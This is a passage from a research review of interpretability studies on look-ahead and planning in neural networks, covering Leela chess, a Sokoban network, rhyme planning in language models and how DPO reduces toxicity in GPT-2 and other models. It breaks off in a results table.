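| KL(y‖π), as in fine-tuning | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 0.002, 0.035, 0.962 |
| KL(π‖y), as in tree search | 0.32, 0.17, 0.51 | 0.086, 0.049, 0.865 |

With the weak penalty, the losing move keeps almost 9% of the probability under the search's formula but only 0.2% under the fine-tuning formula. The search's penalty grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move the policy proposes, so it resists large cuts to the probability of bad moves as well as good ones.

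The search's formula also lacks the Bayesian reading. In a posterior, the odds between two outputs depend only on their own prior probabilities and rewards, but α in the search's formula depends on every legal move, so a strong third move can change the odds between two other moves. Grill and colleagues note that "prior", the usual name for the policy in this literature, has no connection to Bayesian statistics.

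More search weakens the penalty. With 30 legal moves and c = 2, λ is about 0.15 after 100 visits and 0.02 after 10,000. Visit shares match the optimum only approximately, partly because the estimates Q change during the search. If Q and the optimum stayed fixed, each move's share would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of its optimal probability, or about 0.035 for 30 moves and 800 visits.

The result is an example of a known mechanism, search, producing a KL-regularized optimum. Leela's policy network learns to approximate the move probabilities that such a search produces in a single forward pass, and researchers have examined its activations to find out how.

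### The first evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge from the current board alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They kept the about 22,500 puzzles that the full Leela network solved and a smaller Leela network could not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

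The researchers used activation patching to find which squares mattered. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and chose changes that affected the full network's answer a lot but the smaller network's only a little. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered board into the run on the original board.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect averaged only 0.55. In the knight example, then, the network's choice of g6 depends on what it has stored at h4, where no piece has yet moved.

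The attention head L12H12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When the researchers set that single connection to zero and left the head's other 4,095 connections alone, the correct move's log-odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing all the other connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, but left the connection to its starting square. The network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack from its new position. Blocking the heads for the moving piece in this way lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in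 60% of puzzles with longer continuations.

Given the first move's landing square, a probe could also identify from the activations where the third move would land, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. This result shows that the information is present, and the interventions show that the network uses information stored on the same squares.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so they claim only that Leela uses it in some positions. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. The researchers also studied only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

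### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. Head L12H12 responded to similar patterns of squares at different points in a line of play, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. But its role varied with the pattern. It mattered more than any other head in some three-move puzzles, while in others no single head mattered much.

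Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave about half its probability to each of two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This shows that the network uses information about the later moves of both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one first move automatically raises that of the other. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

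A newer and stronger Leela network uses largely separate features for rival moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simpler replacements for the network's layers. These break its activations into features, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the top two moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other.

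In one position, Leela gave a probability of only 28.8% to a queen capture on h7 that was checkmate. When the researchers copied the rook-defense feature onto h7, as if a rook guarded that square, the probability fell to 9.3%. When they removed a feature that detected one of White's own pawns, it rose to 90.6%. The network therefore computes something about each move's merits. Separate features do not show that it searches, though, because its output layer scores each move from its starting and landing squares, which encourages separate computations even in a network that never looks ahead.

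### When look-ahead loses to habit

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's look-ahead can find the right move without determining the output. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not at the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 after applying selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues.

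The look-ahead mechanism still operated in these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and the connection in L12H12 affected the correct move's probability. But late layers shifted toward safer moves, and many correct solutions required a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in one late layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. In a separate set of forgotten puzzles, this recovered 71.7% of the solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

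They then ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to check whether the training target had caused the forgetting. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. So the network contained a mechanism that found the right move, but its output was far from the distribution it was trained to imitate. These positions probably never appeared in training. A network can therefore look ahead without matching its training target.

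Maia-3, a chess transformer fitted to human games, provides a comparison with conditioning because it takes a player's rating as an input and predicts how someone at that level would move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, and removed each attention head in turn to find where the computation happened. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.52 to 0.88 of the network's eight layers as the rating rose.

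Conditioning this predictor on greater skill therefore changed how it computed moves as well as which moves it predicted. But Litman's results do not show that it searches deeper as skill increases. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to later layers, and the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, although a longer calculation should need more layers.

### A Sokoban network that builds paths

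In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies, called DRC, stacks three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. It keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier calculation.

Developers train DRC by reinforcement learning. In one version, it receives 10 points for solving a level, gains a point when a box moves onto a target, loses a point when a box moves off one, and loses 0.1 points for each step. It has no built-in simulator of the game. It also has no base model, so the posterior formula for fine-tuning doesn't apply, but DRC can show what reward training can build inside a network.

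Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, defined planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and letting them influence behavior. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

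The routes improved with extra computation. When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for the first five steps of a level, the probes' predictions of the player's later moves became steadily more accurate. In some levels, the network first represented a blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These examples suggest that the network evaluates routes, but the researchers describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

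They tested whether the routes affect what the network does, using levels with a short and a long way to the same goal. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in the following percentages of cases, depending on the layer they changed.

| Intervention | Patterns from trained probes | Patterns from random probes |
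|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Redirect a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The intervention blocked the short route throughout the level, so some detour is unsurprising. The network's completion of the long route is more informative, because the researchers indicated only the start.

### How the paths grow and disappear

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this process to the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square. In some channels, called path channels, a high number means a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. Some path channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others represent later moves, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

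Of the 96 channels, they classified 59 as path channels. Erasing those channels' memory of previous steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they erased the memory of only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the other group, the drop was 41.3%.

The calculation starts with path segments next to boxes and targets. Kernels, which are small grids of weights, then extend these segments. For example, if the "right" channel is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right. Other kernels extend paths backward from targets or around corners. Straight extensions have larger weights than turns, so a path usually continues straight until it meets an obstacle. When a path from a box joins one from a target, the network has a complete route.

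Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these activations back along the path, weakening it until another route can replace it. In one level, a path from the target went up, turned right and reached a wall. The negative signal then moved back to an earlier junction, where a different turn led to the box. When the researchers made the wall's activations positive, the dead end stayed active and the network represented a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same intervention at dead ends prevented the path from weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions.

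If there are two possible routes for the same box, channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the most active one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active. They found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other networks trained from different random seeds, and mutual suppression in most of them.

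Their account also helped them repair failures on larger levels. The network had trained on 10-by-10 grids, and on much larger ones the path activations faded before the ends could meet. The original network could solve a zigzag level up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25 and let the network solve a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. Multiplying all the weights didn't work as well. The paper's main text gives the factor for a 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. For these tests, a small probe replaced the usual output layer, which only accepts the original grid size.

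### Do these networks search?

To search internally, a network must have candidates, evaluate each one, select among them, and represent the criterion it uses. The table compares the evidence for the chess and Sokoban networks.

| Part of search | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Later moves from two lines affect the choice | Several path segments are active at once |
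| Evaluation | Features of a position raise or lower particular moves, but no one has found a score for a whole line | Obstacles weaken the paths that lead to them |
| Selection | The output layer turns scores into probabilities, as in any such network | Competing directions suppress each other, and removing the connections stops this |
| Represented criterion | No one has shown that a represented objective ranks the lines | Path strength acts as a score, but differs from the training reward |

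The Sokoban network meets the first three requirements, and interventions provide evidence for each. Its kernels also encode where a push would take a box, which is part of a model of the game. Whether it meets the fourth requirement depends on how explicitly a network must represent its criterion. Taufeeque and colleagues compare path strength to a value function because targets and obstacles change path strength, and the network uses it to choose between routes. But path strength does not record the penalty for each step.

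A test with two partly completed routes, one 13 steps long and the other 7, showed the difference. When each route needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first, not because it counts their steps. An observer who saw only ordinary games could conclude that the network minimizes path length.

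Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimizes for an objective. That conclusion is reasonable if a distributed score counts as an explicit objective. On a stricter reading, the network would need a representation of the goal that researchers could replace to make it plan for something else. The interventions described here changed the route to a target, not the goal of filling targets. The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can alter its plan.

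The evidence supports look-ahead in Leela but doesn't settle whether the network searches. Leela has a value output that predicts the winner, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. But the researchers obtained those ratings by running the network separately on each position, so the ratings don't show that the network evaluates and compares the positions in the single pass that chooses a move.

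### From boards to text

Leela shows that a network can learn look-ahead when it is trained only to match a distribution. This doesn't establish how likely a fine-tuned language model is to do the same, because Leela's targets come from an explicit search, and Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly.

Games also give networks convenient places to store plans. Leela can put information about a future move on the square where the piece will land, and its attention can carry that information between any two squares. The Sokoban network can reuse the same small kernels across the board, because a push works the same way everywhere. Language has no fixed board, and a sentence has far more possible continuations than a game has legal moves. Later words also have no positions yet when a language model chooses the present one. Taufeeque and colleagues say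 that even in Sokoban, a transformer might learn a different algorithm from the one their recurrent network learned. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, so planning does not depend entirely on recurrence.

The amount of computation before each choice can also affect how complete a network's plan is. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a Sokoban network with two recurrent layers started with less complete plans than one with four, but caught up over the next few moves. A language model could likewise spread a calculation over several tokens.

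## Rhyming couplets: whether language models choose the last word in advance

Researchers use rhyming couplets to study whether language models plan ahead. The first line sets the rhyme, and the model has to write several more words before it reaches the rhyming word at the end of the second. It could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme only when it gets to the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce good couplets, so to try to tell which one a model uses, researchers read and change its activations at the end of the first line, before it has written any of the second.

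*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next even if it didn't, so this is only forward planning. Look-ahead, as used here, requires backward planning, because otherwise information about a later word doesn't affect the present one.

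### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the first causal evidence that a language model chooses a rhyme in advance. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder to break the model's activations into features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line.

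The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (recounted in *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The line no longer contained the comparison introduced by "like", so the planned word had shaped the words before it. Injecting a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", could make the line end in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. When the researchers tried the intervention at each token of a prompt in turn, it worked only at the line break.

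*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes several limits of this evidence. The test of different positions used a single poem. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied, and they could not tell whether their transcoder had missed the features or the model had not planned. They also did not quantify the strength of their interventions, and a strong enough intervention might produce a word that the model would never have planned. Maar and colleagues add that Lindsey's study did not analyze the last word of the first line, where a model could also store the rhyme. Because the model's weights are private, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, so later researchers turned to open models.

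### Criteria for planning

In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), proposed a test that works for any kind of text. They also break activations into features, and they count a feature as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

- Its direction in the activations promotes that token when passed straight to the output layer.
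- Suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If suppression works only just before the token appears, they classify the token as improvised.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues about the sound seemed to combine with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

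The same model did appear to plan in some computer programs. In 60 short programming problems that it had solved, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They could not classify the other 36. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs of values by their second element, written x[1] in Python. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model chose a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

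Another of their examples is less convincing. The model used the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 for the nth tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. That word apparently comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers, and the model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" couldn't yet contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature there did change the program, but possibly by disrupting how the model handles the number 2 in general.

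### Steering 23 open models

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on many more models. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 lines ending in each rhyme, then subtracted one average from the other. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at the same token in a new line.

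Gemma2 9B continued "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward the "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. All but the models weakest at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering indicated the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines indicated theirs.

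This is good evidence that the end of the first line influences the whole second line, but part of the effect could come from the topic. Lines that end in "night" or "light" may share a vocabulary of darkness and brightness, and the averages could reflect that vocabulary as well as the sound. A model that favored these words would then be more likely to produce an "-ight" ending, even if it hadn't prepared for one.

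Steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers traced the effect to two attention heads that read from both the line break and the last word before it. Copying these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the next token in four couplets. The heads read from the same two places throughout the second line, but they usually affected the output only near the end of that line.

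Maar and colleagues also tested whether models plan a particular noun when answering questions. A model that is about to answer "elephant" needs to write "an" first, while "whale" needs "a". Steering the activations at the question mark from one noun to the other shifted the article toward the one the new noun needs in all 23 models. The article comes immediately before the noun, though, so this involves planning much less far ahead than choosing the end of a line.

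### How planning changes with size

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen published a study of five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also began with the choice between "a" and "an", using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed, doing so more than 80% of the time.

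The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. Most of this effect depends on an intermediate step in which the planned noun activates features for saying "an". The effect became much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, so that the "accountant" features could promote "an" only directly, by resembling its representation.

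The couplets gave less evidence of planning. Given 985 first lines, the largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The earlier words in the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

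But the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, then had the model complete them while steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both kinds of line. They conclude that the Qwen models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect that the line is ending cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound. In the largest models, a few features also seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

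Maar and colleagues did find backward planning in Qwen models, and differences in the tests may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak hint in the second line could affect the missing word. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which gave it a strong signal about the rhyme regardless of the words in between. That signal could have hidden a small amount of preparation. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. Together, the two results suggest that preparation in these models is weak rather than absent.

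### Information that a model stores but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word of the second line from activations at different tokens. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the word clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

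A probe at the line break can predict the last word of the next line even if the model hasn't planned it. Suppose a model that reads a line ending in "fright" finishes the next line with "night" 60% of the time. A probe that detects only "fright" can then predict "night" and be right 60% of the time, although the activations contain nothing about the second line. The line break comes just after the rhyme word, and attention routinely copies information from earlier tokens. Ma and Rui point out that it could copy the rhyme to the line break even if no later computation reads it from there.

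Hanna and Ameisen showed the same gap between what a model stores and what it uses in short stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. The probes did fairly well on some models, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers then replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried this on, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal usually did not change.

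To test whether models use the rhyme stored at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced a prompt's activations with those from a line with a different ending. In one pair of prompts, a woman felt a sudden sense of "fright" or "fear". When this worked, the model continued the "fright" prompt with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one token.

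| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing a single layer there redirected up to 63% of its lines (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%), compared with at most 7% in any of the other 13 models. These estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but steering gave the same overall pattern with more data. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

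### Why the position matters

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30, this loses most of its effect, and replacing the activations at the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, nearly as many as when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best layer. A researcher who replaced activations only at the last word in a late layer, or only at the line break in an early one, would have concluded that this model does not plan its rhymes.

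The experiments also don't show that the model needs the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to individual tokens in Gemma3 27B. When they blocked either the line break or the last word, the model could still rhyme and plan well. It failed only when they blocked both. The model therefore has two sources for the rhyme, and changing one can redirect the line even though the other would have been enough to produce a rhyme.

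An intervention near the output can lead to the opposite error. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) first presented results from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the finding in Haiku. One poem stopped just before the rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". Injecting a feature for "around" at the final token raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while injecting it earlier had no effect. But the final token came immediately before the output, not at the line break, and a feature that promotes a word will make it more likely there whether or not the model plans. A correction in July 2026 withdrew the claim that the two sites were the same and added that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

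In September 2026, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* followed this up with four open base models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the tests again stopped the prompt just before the rhyme word. In a separate experiment, three of the models wrote 8,640 whole lines from prompts that ended at a line break, so they had something to plan. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made 703 out of 720 lines begin with that word, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the prompt.

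These features might have been the wrong ones, since Jacopin selected them for promoting a particular word and a plan could take another form. Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the change, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The two poems' activations differed at the line break, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test.

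Jacopin describes the plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and considers improvisation the simplest explanation. I think the result is narrower than that, because the patch left the last word of the preceding line unchanged and the model could still read the original rhyme from it. Maar and colleagues steered small models at that word, and their tests suggested that the steering affected the rest of the line. The small models may prepare for a rhyme without moving information about it to the line break, and the larger Qwen and Llama models might do the same.

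### A planned word, a comparison and a lasting goal

Most of the couplet experiments changed a rhyme rather than a chosen word, so it is easy to read too much into them. A model that stores "-ight" after reading "fright" has recorded a sound from the first line, and many last words would still fit it. Storing the sound counts as looking ahead only if it changes the earlier words of the second line.

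The strongest evidence that a model plans a particular word a whole line ahead comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where interventions on "rabbit" and "green" changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. Over shorter distances, Qwen-3-14B plans nouns that determine an article, and Gemma-2-2B appears to plan some tokens in code. For rhymes, Maar and colleagues found weaker evidence of preparation in all 23 of their models, and Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation in Qwen. Whether models use the line break is a separate question, and researchers have shown that Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B do.

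No one has shown that a model compares candidate words to choose a plan. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, and it used "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". This shows that two candidates were available, but any language model gives probabilities to several words, and removing the most likely one leaves the next. A comparison would also need a score for each ending. Researchers could look for such a score by making an ending harder to fit into a sensible sentence, without changing how well it rhymes, and checking whether the ending's representation weakened before the line began. The evidence for search is weaker here than in the Sokoban network, where researchers found competing routes whose representations weakened at obstacles.

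These experiments also do not show a lasting goal, which a goal-directed circuit would pursue across many situations. The plan serves a rhyme requested in the prompt for one couplet, and it has no further use once the line ends. In Haiku, the planned-word features were active only at the line break. The mechanisms also seem to be specific to their tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the heads carrying rhymes in Gemma2 9B contributed little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that Qwen acquires separate planning abilities instead of one general mechanism.

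### Pretraining or later training

If the base model already plans, planning is part of the prior, and a posterior obtained by fine-tuning could inherit it. Maar and colleagues found signs of backward planning in base models, and the effect at the line break appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Tuned models generally rhymed more consistently and had higher planning scores, so later training seems to strengthen the ability.

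Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from code. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The comparison favors the tuned model, because the researchers selected problems that it had solved, but the base model failed only on planning problems. On the tetrahedral numbers problem, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning helped the model choose between plans that pretraining had already made possible.

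Pretraining rewards looking ahead even though it scores one token at a time. In Hanna and Ameisen's set of nouns, 105 of 458 need "an". A predictor that used only this proportion would have an average loss of about 0.54 nats per article, while one that had already identified the noun could reduce this almost to zero. The gain is limited to the article. If the model gives "a" the higher probability where the human author wrote "an", it still sees the correct article when it predicts the noun, so the mistake does not carry over to later predictions.

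In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own text. If it writes "a" when the best noun needs "an", it must choose a different noun or make a grammatical error, and either could lower the reward for the whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on models to plan. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Instruction tuning often combines imitation of written examples with training on rewards, so comparisons between base and tuned models can't separate their effects. The evidence from Haiku comes only from the finished model. To find out what reward training adds, researchers would have to repeat the couplet interventions on the same model just before and just after reward training.

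## Preference-tuned models examined inside: what fine-tuning changes

Researchers have compared models just before and just after training on preferences or rewards to find out what that training adds. These comparisons cover toxic language, misleading hints, conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, and mathematics. The tuned model usually relies on many of the earlier model's components, but training changes how strongly it uses them and in which contexts.

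### Direct preference optimization

Several of these studies use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a way to train toward the posterior without a separate reward model. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, gives the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l:

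P(w over l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). At the posterior, an answer's reward equals β·log(π*/π₀) plus a constant. Both answers have the same constant, so it cancels. DPO therefore adjusts the model π to minimize

−log σ(β·log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β·log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

averaged over all the pairs.

In the earlier example with three answers, the posterior at β = 1 raised the third answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.37 and lowered the first answer's from 0.7 to about 0.35. The two log-ratios differ by 2, as do the two rewards, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If people prefer the third answer to the first in 88% of comparisons, the posterior fits that pair exactly.

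A real network may not reach the target distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of a network that can represent only some distributions. The result of training then depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, and some proportions push the model opposite to the intended direction, even with unlimited data.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the exact posterior can also favor an answer that people dislike. If the base model gives a bad answer 100 times the probability of a good one, and the good one has a reward 2 points higher, then at β = 1 the posterior still favors the bad answer by about 13.5 to 1. A tuned model that still favors a bad answer may therefore have reached the optimum.

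### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model with about 355 million weights. They first trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations to distinguish toxic comments from ordinary ones, and it was right 94% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then looked for weights that push activations in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons outside its attention heads. A neuron's key vector determines how strongly it responds to the current activations, and its value vector is what it then adds to them. They selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe, many of which promoted curses or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last-layer activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305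 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

For DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair normally and the other while the researchers used the probe to steer it toward toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic value vectors also hardly changed.

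Tuning left the toxic neurons in place, but they responded less because the activations reaching them had shifted. The shift was the sum of many tiny changes in earlier layers. Much of it came from neurons that were almost inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an almost inactive neuron has a slightly negative response, so changing its value vector in one direction pushes the activations slightly in the opposite direction.

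To reverse the effect of DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and the model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse. The tuned model could therefore still produce toxic text with its old components. But a tenfold increase makes these neurons much more sensitive than they were in the original model, so the experiment does not establish that DPO worked by quieting them.

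Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in four models. They set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores. The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different toxicity classifier.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with toxic neurons patched | Original with four groups patched |
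|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

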